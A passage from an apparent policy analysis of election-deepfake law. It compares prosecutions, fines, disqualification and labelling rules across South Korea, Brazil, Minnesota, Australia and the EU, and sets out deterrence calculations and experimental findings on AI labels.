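A larger case in South Gyeongsang province suggests that prosecutors may prefer other charges. Police investigated current and former officials and others over claims that Governor Park Wan-su's campaign had used civil servants and made deepfake videos. In August 2026 the Changwon District Court refused to detain four suspects, three current or former officials and the head of a design company. The judges considered detention unnecessary because the suspects had settled homes and social ties and evidence had already been collected, according to 서울신문's *선거법 위반 혐의 경남도 전·현직 공무원 등 4명 구속영장 기각* (2026).

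On 2 December, the day before the time limit expired, 정 (2026) reported in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* that prosecutors had charged ten of the twelve people referred by police. Nine face charges of paying or receiving money for promotional videos, and three, some of them among the nine, face charges of taking part in an election as public officials. None of these charges depends on whether the videos looked real. Prosecutors can prove a payment with bank records, but a deepfake charge requires them to argue about realism and campaign purpose.

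### What the police figures show

By 27 May 2026, a week before the local elections, police had caught 921 people on suspicion of spreading false claims and smears, up from 371 on 13 April, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site. The interior ministry did not say how many of them had used deepfakes. Final police figures show that officers investigated 87 people for deepfake campaigning over the whole election, so at most 87 of the 921, less than a tenth, were deepfake cases.

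박 (2026) reports in *경찰, '6·3 지선' 선거사범 4191명 검거...가짜뉴스 유포 32.5%* that police caught 4,191 people for election offences of all kinds between 3 February and election day. They sent 265 of them to prosecutors and detained eight. By the December deadline they had sent 2,583 people to prosecutors, about 90% of them after the vote.

Prosecutors then charged 1,947 (29%) of the 6,729 people whom the authorities had formally booked as suspects (윤, 2026, *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*). Those charged included 138 election winners, for whom the possible loss of office may matter more than any fine.

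Deepfake cases account for about 1% of the 8,192 people whom police investigated, but they are growing quickly. Police sent 26 people to prosecutors for deepfake campaigning in 2026, up from three at the presidential election a year earlier. The election commission's takedown requests barely changed between the two votes, so the rise probably does not reflect a large increase in deepfakes. It may partly reflect changes in policing, since 2026 was the first election for which police alone investigated all election crimes, and they had 2,096 investigators in dedicated teams at 279 stations. Local elections also have far more candidates than a presidential race, and an investigator in a small district may find it easier to identify who made a video.

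### The fine in Fortaleza

During the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, in north-eastern Brazil, the candidate Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support him. AI had altered their speech so that they said, in Portuguese, roughly "I'm with Leitão". Leitão's rival André Fernandes took the case to court, and a local electoral judge fined Leitão R$15,000.

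The regional court cancelled the fine because it did not believe the video could help or harm any candidacy. A single justice of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, restored it. Leitão asked the full court to overrule him, and on 8 May 2026 the justices unanimously refused (*Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118*, 2026).

Leitão's lawyers argued that the video was obviously a crudely edited joke, that Brazil's Supreme Federal Court protects satire and exaggeration, and that regional courts reserved the word "deepfake" for material that looks real. The TSE replied that the ban is "objective", so fabricating content for electoral purposes is enough to break it, and a complainant does not have to show that the result could mislead anyone. The justices also refused to reduce the fine, saying that an amount within the legal limits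 is not disproportionate.

The court dropped the need to prove a risk of deception, but Brazil's ban still requires a purpose of harming or favouring a candidacy. Leitão's purpose was plain, since he was a candidate who had posted endorsements of himself.

The regional court in Paraíba (TRE-PB) came closer to strict liability. It upheld a fine of R$6,500 on a candidate whose campaign had published AI-manipulated material without a label. She said she had not known of the manipulation, but the judges held that this did not affect her responsibility for what her campaign published.

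Article 57-D protects free expression online but forbids anonymity, and lawyers used to dispute whether its fine applied to people who posted under their own names. The TSE has settled that it does when they abuse free expression online. Training slides from TRE-MT, the regional court in Mato Grosso, state that a judge can still impose the fine if a deepfake is removed.

Leitão might have won a few months later, because the realism test that the TSE adopted in September 2026 is close to the one his lawyers had proposed. A judge applying it would have to decide whether a viewer could believe that Tom Cruise follows municipal politics in Fortaleza.

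The fine was also too late to affect the contest, because the final ruling came some 18 months after the runoff, which Leitão won by about 11,000 votes. Nothing suggests that the video decided the result, but a campaign that expected it to win even a few hundred votes could have seen a R$15,000 fine as a low price for them.

### When a fine costs less than the benefit

The Fortaleza calculation can be generalized. Let *p* be the chance that the maker of a deepfake has to pay a fine, *F* the size of the fine and *B* the value of the deepfake to its maker. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, so a maker who considers only money is deterred when *p* is greater than *B* ÷ *F*.

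South Korea's figures allow a rough estimate of *p*. The election commission's 10,319 takedown requests and the 26 referrals of 2026 work out to one referral for every 397 posts. If a court convicted all 26 and fined each the 10-million-won minimum, the expected fine would be about 25,000 won (US$17) per post.

That estimate understates the risk to a prolific poster. If each person wrote ten of the deleted posts, the chance of referral would be 2.5% per person and the expected fine about 250,000 won, or US$170. Other simplifications make the estimate too high, because the commission missed some posts, its requests continued after 27 May, and the Ulsan court's fine was a fifth of the minimum used here.

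A campaign has more to gain from a deepfake than an individual supporter does. The next table uses Australian penalties to show how likely the maximum fine would have to be to deter each of them. The calculation assumes that a deepfake is worth A$20,000 to the campaign, perhaps the price of advertising to the same number of voters, and that the supporter gets A$200 of satisfaction from posting one.

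| Law and maximum fine | Chance needed to deter the campaign (A$20,000) | Chance needed to deter the supporter (A$200) |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, individual: A$5,000 | Impossible | 4% |
| South Australia, organisation: A$10,000 | Impossible | 2% |
| New South Wales, individual: A$6,600 | Impossible | 3% |
| New South Wales, organisation: A$33,000 | 61% | 0.6% |
| Lapsed federal bill: A$330,000 | 6% | 0.06% |

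"Impossible" means the benefit exceeds the maximum fine, so even certain punishment would leave the campaign better off. Courts rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds are higher. On these assumptions, the South Australian fine could discourage a supporter if courts punished one in 25 offenders, but it would be only a modest expense for a well-funded campaign.

The chance of punishment also depends on who posts. A campaign that publishes a deepfake under its own name, as Leitão did, is almost certain to face a complaint from its rival. If the chance of a A$33,000 fine in New South Wales is then 90%, the expected penalty is A$29,700, and the A$20,000 deepfake isn't worth making. If the campaign quietly gives the file to a supporter with an anonymous account and the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty falls to A$1,650. A higher fine for organisations therefore gives them a reason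 to hide their involvement.

Anonymous makers escape prosecution because investigators must link an account to a person before they can charge anyone. This takes time and often requires the platform's help, which foreign companies may be slow to give, judging by South Korea's experience with deletion requests. A maker who posts only once from a disposable account leaves little to investigate.

People abroad who post political deepfakes are even harder to punish, and some do it for money. Roth and Gotsis cite an ABC News report from March 2026 about foreign Facebook accounts that used AI-made versions of Pauline Hanson, the leader of Australia's One Nation party. They also describe claims that people post political deepfakes on fake news channels to earn advertising revenue or platform payments to popular creators. A state prosecutor can do little to an overseas page owner who earns a few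 hundred dollars this way. Cutting off the payments would work better, but only the platform can do that.

Multiplying a penalty by its probability understates how much some penalties deter. A 1% chance of six months in prison works out at less than two days, but most people would fear it far more than that figure suggests. A trial can also embarrass a candidate more than a fine would. Prison and embarrassment matter most to people with jobs, reputations and known addresses, who are also the most likely to be deterred by a warning.

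### Lawsuits by candidates and voters

A private lawsuit can go ahead even if no prosecutor takes up the case. In Minnesota, injured candidates, the person depicted, the state attorney general, and county and city attorneys can all seek an injunction. The mayoral candidate in the hospital clip could seek one both as the person depicted and as an injured candidate, but a voter deceived by the clip could not.

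Before the courts blocked it, California's AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake, including voters, sue the person who distributed it for an injunction or damages. Such a right addresses the problem of fakes that flatter a candidate, since the only candidates they harm are the rivals who lose votes to them. But it also lets any supporter of a candidate sue an opponent's supporter.

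Brazilian voters cannot sue either, and candidates who sue gain little money. Fernandes won a fine but received none of it, because electoral fines go to the public fund that finances political parties. Large parties can afford to sue anyway, since they employ election lawyers throughout a campaign and file many petitions. An independent commentator they sue may have to respond without a lawyer.

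Elsewhere, a person shown in a deepfake has to rely on older causes of action. Roth and Gotsis list defamation, passing off (a claim against someone who exploits another person's identity) and copyright. Citing a 2021 law journal article by Ray, they note that defamation claims are slow and expensive. Defamation also requires harm to a reputation, so it does not cover a fake endorsement that makes its subject look good. Voters cannot sue over harm to someone else's reputation.

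Many of these cases are never filed because they cost too much. If a lawyer charges US$400 an hour and needs 40 hours to prepare and argue for an urgent injunction, the bill is US$16,000, sixteen times the maximum fine for a first offender in Minnesota. A presidential campaign could easily afford this, but it might exceed the budget of a candidate for a town council. The candidate would also have to know whom to sue, so the anonymous and foreign makers who escape prosecution escape most lawsuits too.

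When a victim files a criminal complaint, the state bears the cost of pursuing the case. In Taiwan, a man in his sixties spread an AI-made picture on Facebook showing a candidate for mayor of Taipei with a naked woman and drugs. The candidate filed a complaint, and prosecutors treated the case as aggravated defamation. They suspended the prosecution for two years and ordered the man to attend ten classes on the law, according to 서울신문's *“시장 후보가 나체 여성과 마약을?”…‘가짜 사진’ 퍼뜨린 60대男, 결국* (2026), which reported the outcome on 12 October, several weeks before the city voted. The candidate had agreed to a settlement. Prosecutors could act this quickly partly because they had an identifiable suspect and did not take him to trial.

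A regulator could also take on the cost. In November 2025 the Australian senator David Pocock introduced a bill to let people complain when someone shares an AI-made imitation of their face or voice without consent, at any time, not only during elections. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, could order platforms and hosting services to remove the material, and offenders would face civil penalties of up to 500 penalty units, or A$165,000. As of 21 April 2026, parliament had not debated the bill.

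## Disqualifying candidates and removing them from office

In South Korea, an election winner loses the seat if a court fines them 1 million won (about US$680) or more for an election offence. In Minnesota, a state or local candidate convicted under the deepfake ban forfeits the nomination or office. Brazil's electoral courts can cancel a candidacy or remove a winner over unlawful synthetic media without any criminal conviction. The three rules differ most in how closely an accuser must link the candidate to the synthetic media.

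### Brazil's abuse-of-power route

A petition about campaign advertising, the procedure used in the football and Fortaleza cases, can lead to deletion and a fine but not to removal from office. To seek removal, a party, coalition, candidate or electoral prosecutor must file a separate action, known by its Portuguese initials AIJE, under Complementary Law 64 of 1990. Defendants have five days to answer and can call up to six witnesses. If the judges find that someone abused economic or political power or misused the media, they can cancel the registration that lets a candidate stand, or the diploma that lets a winner take office. They also bar those responsible from standing for eight years after the election.

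In 2024 the TSE changed its advertising rules so that breaking the deepfake ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and leads to loss of the candidate's registration or mandate. Taken literally, the rule makes that penalty automatic, however short the clip or small its audience.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), adopted unanimously on 2 March, is more graduated. It treats the use of AI-made content in breach of election rules as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power. The same paragraph covers anyone who spreads false or decontextualised information online, including through messaging services, to harm an opponent or help a candidate. In his vote, Justice Nunes Marques noted that election resolutions cannot create penalties not found in statute. Removal must therefore rest on the 1990 law, whose tests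 allow a judge to decide that a breach was too minor to justify it.

Under the 2026 advertising rules, the TSE can investigate missing labels and breaches of the 72-hour blackout, as well as deepfakes, as possible abuse that could lead to disqualification or removal. A candidate who reposts a labelled cartoon of a rival two days before the vote could in theory face a removal case.

### What the accuser has to prove

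Since 2010, the law has required judges to consider only how grave the circumstances were, not whether the conduct could have changed the result. The TSE looks at how blameworthy the conduct was and how much it affected the balance of the contest. In a ruling on the 2022 elections, summarised in a bulletin by the TSE (2025), the justices found that an organised scheme to drive voters to the polls in exchange for votes was an abuse of economic power, citing its context and reach.

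A less serious breach brings only a fine. TRE-ES, the regional court in Espírito Santo, fined a newly elected councillor who, while on leave to campaign, had posted videos of himself on duty as a municipal guard, but it did not think this serious enough to cancel his diploma.

The eight-year bar applies to people who contributed to the abuse, so the accuser has to show that the candidate took part. Cancellation of the registration or diploma also applies to a candidate who directly benefited, even if somebody else committed the abuse. In the hospital clip case, a rival who won the mayor's office could lose it over a video he never saw, if the judges considered the abuse grave enough.

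The TSE's September ruling narrowed this route to disqualification by limiting what counts as a deepfake. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) reported that stylised avatars, caricatures without a realistic appearance and edits that only improve picture or sound are excluded. Such content would not come under the deepfake ban, but it can still break the labelling requirement, and a false claim can still count as misuse of the media whatever its form.

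The case was decided by one vote. The three dissenting justices thought that the AI-made endorsement by Jair Bolsonaro became unlawful when the party streamed its convention live on social media. If one more justice had agreed, opponents of Flávio Bolsonaro could have cited the ruling in an action to remove him, one of the leading presidential candidates, though they would still have had to prove gravity.

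### Deepfake cases and the nearest removals

The best-known deepfake cases against Brazilian candidates have ended in deletions and fines. Evandro Leitão kept the mayor's office in Fortaleza and paid a R$15,000 fine because his rival's petition concerned advertising. A candidate's deepfake in the town of Pocinhos, Paraíba, also led to a fine, which TRE-PB upheld in *Recurso Eleitoral 0600301-76.2024.6.15.0050* (2025).

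Prominent cases are not representative of what local courts have done. The research institute IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil counted 403 deepfake rulings, one of which may have led to someone losing a candidacy or seat.

The closest case of removal is from Ijuí, in Rio Grande do Sul, where a councillor won re-election in 2024 after posting a video about a rival on his personal profile. In TRE-RS's *Recurso Eleitoral 0600813-75.2024.6.21.0023*, the judges found that the video had spread widely and contained disinformation, obscene and discriminatory language, and political violence against women, and they treated it as misuse of the media. The councillor lost his electoral diploma, and officials had to recalculate how many seats each party had won.

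The summary of that ruling does not mention AI, and the reasoning does not depend on the use of AI. The councillor had posted the video himself, so nobody had to trace its author, and the judges could assess its reach and content directly. A candidate who posted a fabricated video under the same conditions would be in a similar position.

The Ijuí ruling also follows an older line of cases. In October 2021, the TSE removed Fernando Francischini, a state deputy in Paraná, for falsely claiming in a live broadcast on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. Mayors can be removed too, though usually for other kinds of abuse. JOLRN, a local news site, reported that a judge had cancelled the diplomas of the mayor of Lajes and his deputy over irregular public appointments and barred the mayor for eight years.

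### Forfeiture in Minnesota

Minnesota's legislature added forfeiture to its deepfake ban in 2024, for crimes committed on or after 1 July of that year, according to *S.F. No. 3550*, a summary by the state senate's legal staff (Stangl, 2024). A court that convicts a candidate for state or local office under the ban must issue a further judgment that strips the candidate of the nomination or office.

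Minnesota's penalty applies only to candidates who disseminated a deepfake, or agreed to disseminate it, with the knowledge and intent that the ban requires of anyone. Prosecutors have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. A candidate who welcomes a supporter's deepfake and does nothing about it therefore keeps the office. KSTP's *Lawmakers already looking to strengthen new deepfake law* described the penalty more broadly, as aimed at candidates who knowingly allow deepfakes.

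The criminal ban covers candidates for Congress and the presidency, but the forfeiture clause does not, because states cannot add to the qualifications that the US Constitution sets for federal office. Mary Franson, the state legislator who challenged the ban, had re-shared an unlabelled parody of Kamala Harris. Franson could have lost her seat in the legislature if convicted for that, while a member of Congress convicted for sharing the same video would have faced only the fine and jail term.

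A convicted person also cannot be appointed to the forfeited office, or to other offices for which the legislature may set qualifications. This stops a party from returning its candidate to the vacant seat by appointment. The Minnesota House summary of the bill as introduced also describes a bar on holding elected office, but the enacted deepfake statute mentions only appointments.

The court's duty to declare a forfeiture may have exceptions. The deepfake statute refers to an older section on forfeiture, whose heading in the Minnesota Legislature's *Fair Campaign Practices* includes "circumstances where not forfeited". A judge who thought losing office was too harsh a penalty would probably look there first. The lawsuits over the ban have not tested the forfeiture clause, because the people and companies that sued had not been prosecuted.

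### South Korea's one-million-won threshold

Article 264 of South Korea's election act voids a winner's election if a court sentences the winner to prison, or to a fine of one million won or more, for an offence under the act. *Public Official Election Act*, an English translation published by Mexico's federal electoral court (TEPJF), wrongly puts the threshold at a fine "exceeding one million won".

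A conviction also bars a person fined at or above the threshold from voting or standing for election for five years, according to 정광현 (2017), *선거범에 대한 자격제한과 형벌개별화원칙*, a law-journal article on the disqualification of election offenders. After a prison sentence, the period is ten years. A removed winner must also return the campaign expenses that the state reimbursed, according to TEPJF. Resigning after an indictment does not avoid repayment, and losing candidates who receive an equivalent sentence must also repay.

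These rules already apply to deepfakes. The minimum fine for campaigning with one during the 90-day period is 10 million won, ten times the threshold for losing a seat. Even if a judge halved the fine for mitigating circumstances, a winner would lose the seat.

The would-be candidate in Ulsan who was fined 2 million won over the fake magazine cover had no seat to lose, but if the fine becomes final, it will bring a five-year ban on standing for election. That would be an actual disqualification over a deepfake, although newspaper reports focused on the fine.

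Prosecutors charged 138 winners of the June 2026 local elections with offences of all kinds. Few of these cases can concern deepfakes, because police referred only 26 people for deepfake campaigning, and some of them were not candidates.

Because of the threshold, a winner fined 990,000 won keeps the office, while one fined 1 million won loses it. 정광현 argues that these automatic consequences breach the principle that punishment should fit the individual offender, and that they distort the main sentence. A judge who considers removal too harsh has to choose a fine below the threshold, even if the offence deserves a higher one. Judges can do this for most election offences, but the minimum fine for deepfake campaigning is too high to allow it. A candidate who posts one flattering AI-made picture of herself at a market therefore faces the same loss of office as one who fabricates a rival's confession.

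Under South Korea's Article 265, as translated by TEPJF, a winning candidate's election can be void if their campaign manager, accountant, spouse, parent or child committed certain bribery or illegal donation offences. These offences do not concern deepfakes.

In a May 2026 ruling, judges justified the wider rule by reasoning that the benefit goes to the candidate, so it is fair to hold the candidate accountable, Asia Business Daily reported. The case involved the campaign manager of Shin Youngdae, who won a seat in the National Assembly in 2024. The manager had given staff about 100 phones registered under false names and 15 million won in cash to raise Shin's support in a party primary. The same reasoning would apply equally to a campaign manager's deepfake if parliament added the offence to the list.

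### Who loses the office when someone else made the clip

Suppose that a rival wins the mayor's race after the hospital clip circulates. The consequences for him depend on who published it.

| Who published the clip | Brazil | Minnesota | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner himself | Loss of office if grave, and an eight-year bar | Forfeiture on conviction | Election void at a fine of 1 million won or more |
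| His campaign manager, without his knowledge | Loss of office possible, because he benefited; the bar applies to the manager | Winner keeps the office | Winner keeps the office |
| An opponent who wants to frame him | Loss of office possible in theory | Winner keeps the office | Winner keeps the office |

Brazil's rule makes it harder for a candidate to profit from a deniable helper. It also puts an innocent winner at greater risk.

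### Deterrence that does not depend on money

A campaign can weigh a fine against the value of the votes that a deepfake brings in, but it cannot do this with disqualification, which takes away the office itself. Let *p* be the candidate's chance of winning without the fake, *d* the amount by which the fake raises that chance, and *q* the chance that a winner who used it loses the office. The candidate wins and keeps the office with probability (*p* + *d*)(1 − *q*) with the fake and *p* without it, so the fake helps only if *q* is less than *d* ÷ (*p* + *d*).

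The formula does not include the campaign's budget or the value of the office. The results below are for a fake that adds five percentage points.

| Chance of winning without the fake | Chance of removal needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% |

A modest risk of removal should therefore deter a front-runner who cares only about winning this office. An outsider has little to lose from removal, so the ban on running in future elections matters most. Brazil and South Korea can impose this ban on losing candidates too.

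The calculation assumes that a court can connect the candidate to the clip. A front-runner who passes the file to an anonymous supporter sharply lowers *q* in Minnesota and South Korea, where disqualification requires the candidate's own conviction. Like the higher fines for organisations, disqualification therefore gives a campaign a reason to hide its involvement.

### Overriding the voters

Removing a winner cancels the votes of people who may never have seen the clip. In Brazil, when someone files a case that could lead to removal, the TSE (2024) requires the court office to certify what percentage of votes the case could annul. The judges then know from the outset how many voters a removal would affect.

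Supporters of removal can answer that a candidate who deceived voters has no strong claim to their votes, and that voters often get to choose again. Brazil holds a new election after removing a mayor, governor or president, and South Korea does so for a voided district seat. In Brazilian council elections, though, officials recalculate the seats without a new vote, and a colleague from the same party may lose a seat because the annulled votes no longer count.

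When deciding whether to disqualify a candidate over a deepfake, Brazilian judges must consider its reach and its effect on the contest. They do not need proof that it changed the result, which would be nearly impossible to obtain. An implausible joke such as Tom Cruise's fake endorsement in Fortaleza would probably not justify disqualification. South Korea has no equivalent test, because disqualification there depends only on the size of the fine.

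Removal also comes late. Brazilian law treats one year, including appeals, as a reasonable length for a case that could remove someone from office. If the Fortaleza case had been a removal case on the same timetable, the final ruling would have come in May 2026, 16 months into a four-year term. South Korean prosecutors have six months after the vote to bring charges, and the courts then have a year for the trial and two appeals. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, a mayor whose election is later voided can hold office for 18 months.

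Candidates can exploit the delay, since a court that later removes them cannot undo their time in office. But a judge who cancels a registration on incomplete evidence in the last week before the vote may wrongly keep a lawful candidate off the ballot, and only a new election could repair that.

### Planting a fake to blame its target

An opponent could make a deepfake that flatters a candidate, spread it through anonymous accounts and then file a complaint alleging that the candidate benefited from it. The fake would only need to give the court a reason to act, not to persuade voters.

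Planting a fake to get a rival disqualified would fail in Minnesota and South Korea unless the rival shared the clip or prosecutors wrongly convinced a court that the rival had. A candidate who reposts a flattering video without checking it takes some risk in Minnesota, where reckless disregard is enough. In Brazil, the outcome would depend on how serious the judges considered the violation and who they thought had actually benefited. The person who planted the fake would also face a penalty, including an eight-year bar, but only if they were identified.

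Brazil's rule on reversing the burden of proof could make it easier to accuse a candidate falsely, because a candidate who did not make a clip cannot show how AI was used in it. The rule covers petitions about breaches of the advertising rules, including the article that threatens loss of office, and does not expressly exclude removal cases. A judge can avoid the problem by requiring the accuser to prove the candidate's involvement, regardless of who must prove how the clip was made.

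That requirement protects candidates from planted fakes but lets some guilty candidates escape. Investigators rarely find a message in which a candidate approves a deepfake, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as payments to the maker, files on campaign computers, or a campaign account that posts the clip minutes after an anonymous account does. In the South Gyeongsang case, evidence of payments led to charges against campaign staff and others, but not against the governor.

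## Labelling requirements

Labelling requirements need much less proof than disqualification, which depends on showing who made a clip and who gained from it. Anyone who publishes synthetic media must say that it is synthetic, and the post can then usually stay up. Officials don't have to decide whether the scene is false or harms anyone. But the rule relies on publishers' cooperation, and those who want people to believe a fake have the most reason not to label it.

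### Who must label, and how

| Place | Who must label | What needs a label | What the label must convey | Consequence of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states (typical law) | Anyone who publishes it | "Materially deceptive" election content, usually in the last 30 to 120 days | That AI made or altered it | From small fines to jail; the candidate shown can often sue |
| New South Wales, section 189B | Anyone who publishes or distributes it | Realistic invented people, events and places in electoral material | That it is digitally generated | Up to A$2,200, 6 months in prison, or both; A$11,000 for an organisation |
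| Brazil | The person responsible for the campaign advertising | Synthetic media in campaign advertising | That it is fabricated or manipulated, and with which technology | Removal and a fine |
| European Union, AI Act | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Realistic deepfakes, at any time | That it is artificially generated or manipulated | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

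A typical US law requires a clear notice that viewers can see or hear, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata that software can read. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, count 24 states that passed label rules between 2019 and 2025. The rules bind members of the public as well as campaigns, so in most of these states the man who made the hospital clip would have to label it. Almost nobody has litigated these laws, so publishers are unsure which uses of AI they cover. There is no federal equivalent, but in October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed one that would require either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol containing the letters AI, similar to the copyright sign.

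In New South Wales, a label would not exempt the hospital clip from the ban, because the clip shows a real candidate. If the man replaced her with an invented nurse who says the hospital will close, section 189B would apply, and he could publish the video during the campaign if it carried a statement that it is digitally generated. Roth and Gotsis describe no rule on the statement's size or position. The maximum fines under section 189B are a third of those for faking a real person, but the maximum prison term is the same.

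Brazil's TSE has stricter requirements for the label itself, which must be explicit, prominent and accessible and must name the technology used. On printed material, it must appear on every page or side. The requirement covers invented scenes and the use of AI to change a recording's speed, such as slowing down a rival's speech. Platforms that sell promotion for political posts must give advertisers a field for declaring AI use. Labelled content is still subject to the 72-hour blackout before the vote.

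India's February 2026 amendments to its IT Rules, which also shortened takedown deadlines, require suppliers of AI tools to attach a prominent label and, as far as is technically feasible, permanent metadata to what the tools produce. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their posts are synthetic, check the answers and label those that are. These duties apply all year and to all subjects.

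### The European Union's two layers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires both machine-readable marks and visible labels. Companies that supply generative AI systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. People who use those systems professionally must label deepfakes so that an ordinary viewer notices the label without a special tool.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That extension was the only change to Article 50 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that many people mistook for a general delay, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*. For companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, the commitment on making watermark detection work across different systems begins on 2 February 2027, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code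 of Practice means* (2026).

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on the article on 20 July. Under these, a deepfake can show anything that exists or plausibly could, including an invented person, and the maker need not intend to deceive. A synthetic video of a speech by someone who resembles a politician counts, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. If the foreseeable audience includes children or older people, it may be enough that the content would mislead them.

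The largest gap concerns private individuals. The AI Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that individuals make and spread on social media. The man behind the hospital clip would therefore have no duty to label it if he acted alone. If he made it for a campaign that used AI professionally and under its authority, the campaign would have to label it. A company also has no duty to label if it hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. A party could presumably leave labelling to its agency in the same way.

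Platforms that only carry other people's posts have no labelling duty under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominently marking deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms may take against risks to elections. A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires paid political ads to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor, but doesn't require a notice about AI.

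The code of practice sets out what a label should look like. A label must be recognisable without a click, embedded in the content where possible, visible for a "sufficient duration" and perceptible by the time a person first encounters the content, according to Freshfields. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that it must appear at the start of videos. Signatories can add a spoken notice. The EU also offers an optional icon, which people in the Commission's tests understood better with a short word such as "modified" beside it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's AI labeling rules arrive with a voluntary code*.

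A deepfake that is evidently part of a satirical, artistic or fictional work still needs a notice, but its maker can place it where it doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so jokes that are ambiguous or also meant to inform need the ordinary label.

### How authorities find a missing label

In most US states, a candidate shown in an unlabelled deepfake can sue whoever paid for it. If the video shows only an invented person, such as a nurse, there may be nobody with a right to sue. Public authorities could search for missing labels themselves, but Gueorguieva and colleagues note that state election boards often lack the technical capacity.

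One study suggests that campaigns rarely label AI-generated content. Researchers collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates in US elections between 2023 and 2025 and ran the material through AI detectors, which flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The researchers found only one AI notice across all the campaign websites, and it did not identify the content it referred to. They also checked 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged and found no notice from either the candidate or the platform.

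Many of those 505 posts would need no label, because most state laws cover only deceptive material. The detector also makes mistakes. The researchers tested it on 340 images, half of them AI-made, and it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 genuine ones (5.2% of the whole set). That false alarm rate of about 10% is higher than the 6.1% of campaign images that it flagged, so its false alarm rate on campaign photographs must have been lower than in the test. False alarms could still account for a large part of the flagged images. The detector also missed about a third of the AI-made images in the test. A regulator could use the same software to pick posts for inspection, but not to prove that a post needed a label.

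Spending records are not much more useful. The researchers matched 129 candidates to campaign finance reports that listed payments for AI tools, and only four had paid for a tool that can make images or other graphical content. The reports do not show the use of free tools.

The state laws also do not seem to reduce how much AI campaigns use. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after their state's law took effect with candidates elsewhere in the same years. They found no clear difference across all offices. Federal candidates under a state law used slightly less AI, but the researchers warn that this does not show the laws caused the change. Because label laws aim at disclosure, they could work without reducing AI use, so the absence of notices is better evidence of whether they work.

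### Why deceivers don't comply

Labelling a synthetic clip may lose an honest campaign some of its audience's trust, but it removes almost all of the clip's value to a deceptive one. Suppose a convincing fake is worth A$20,000 to a campaign in New South Wales, and a label would destroy that value. The maximum fine for an organisation under section 189B is A$11,000, so the campaign would gain by leaving out the label even if it were certain to pay the maximum. A campaign that uses an invented street scene as decoration, and expects a label to cost it A$1,000 in lost goodwill, would do better to comply once the chance of the maximum fine exceeds about 9%. The fine alone therefore would not deter the first campaign, though the possible prison term might.

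FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey in which 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI and not tell the public. With disclosure, the shares rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. On these answers, many consultants would label without being forced to, but their answers may not match what they do under pressure in the last week of a campaign, as the 505 unlabelled posts suggest.

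### What labels do to belief and sharing

Labels only moderately reduce people's belief in a fake. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Only some of the posts had a label. After an unrelated task, people rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

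Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If belief follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.25 moves the typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 40th. Many people who would have believed the unlabelled post therefore still believed the labelled one.

The wording of a label affected how much it reduced belief. In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-Generated" cut belief by 0.14 standard deviations and one reading "Manipulated" cut it by 0.27. In the second, a notice that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people cut belief by 0.34. Brazil requires a statement that the content is fabricated or manipulated, which is closer to the stronger wording than New South Wales's "digitally generated" is. This comparison is only suggestive, because no participants read a label in Portuguese.

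The labels affected willingness to share the post less than belief, reducing it by an average of 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The plain "AI-generated" notice, which is closest to what most of these laws require, had little effect on what people said they would do with the post. The experiments measured intentions rather than actual sharing. All the images were misleading, so the experiments could not show how labels affect honest uses of AI.

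Experiments suggest that labels can make people doubt true political claims, which is a problem for label laws. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the posts, and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found the same for text among 4,976 American and British participants, even when a person had written the headline. A candidate who clones her own voice to read a truthful promise in another language would probably lose some credibility by labelling it.

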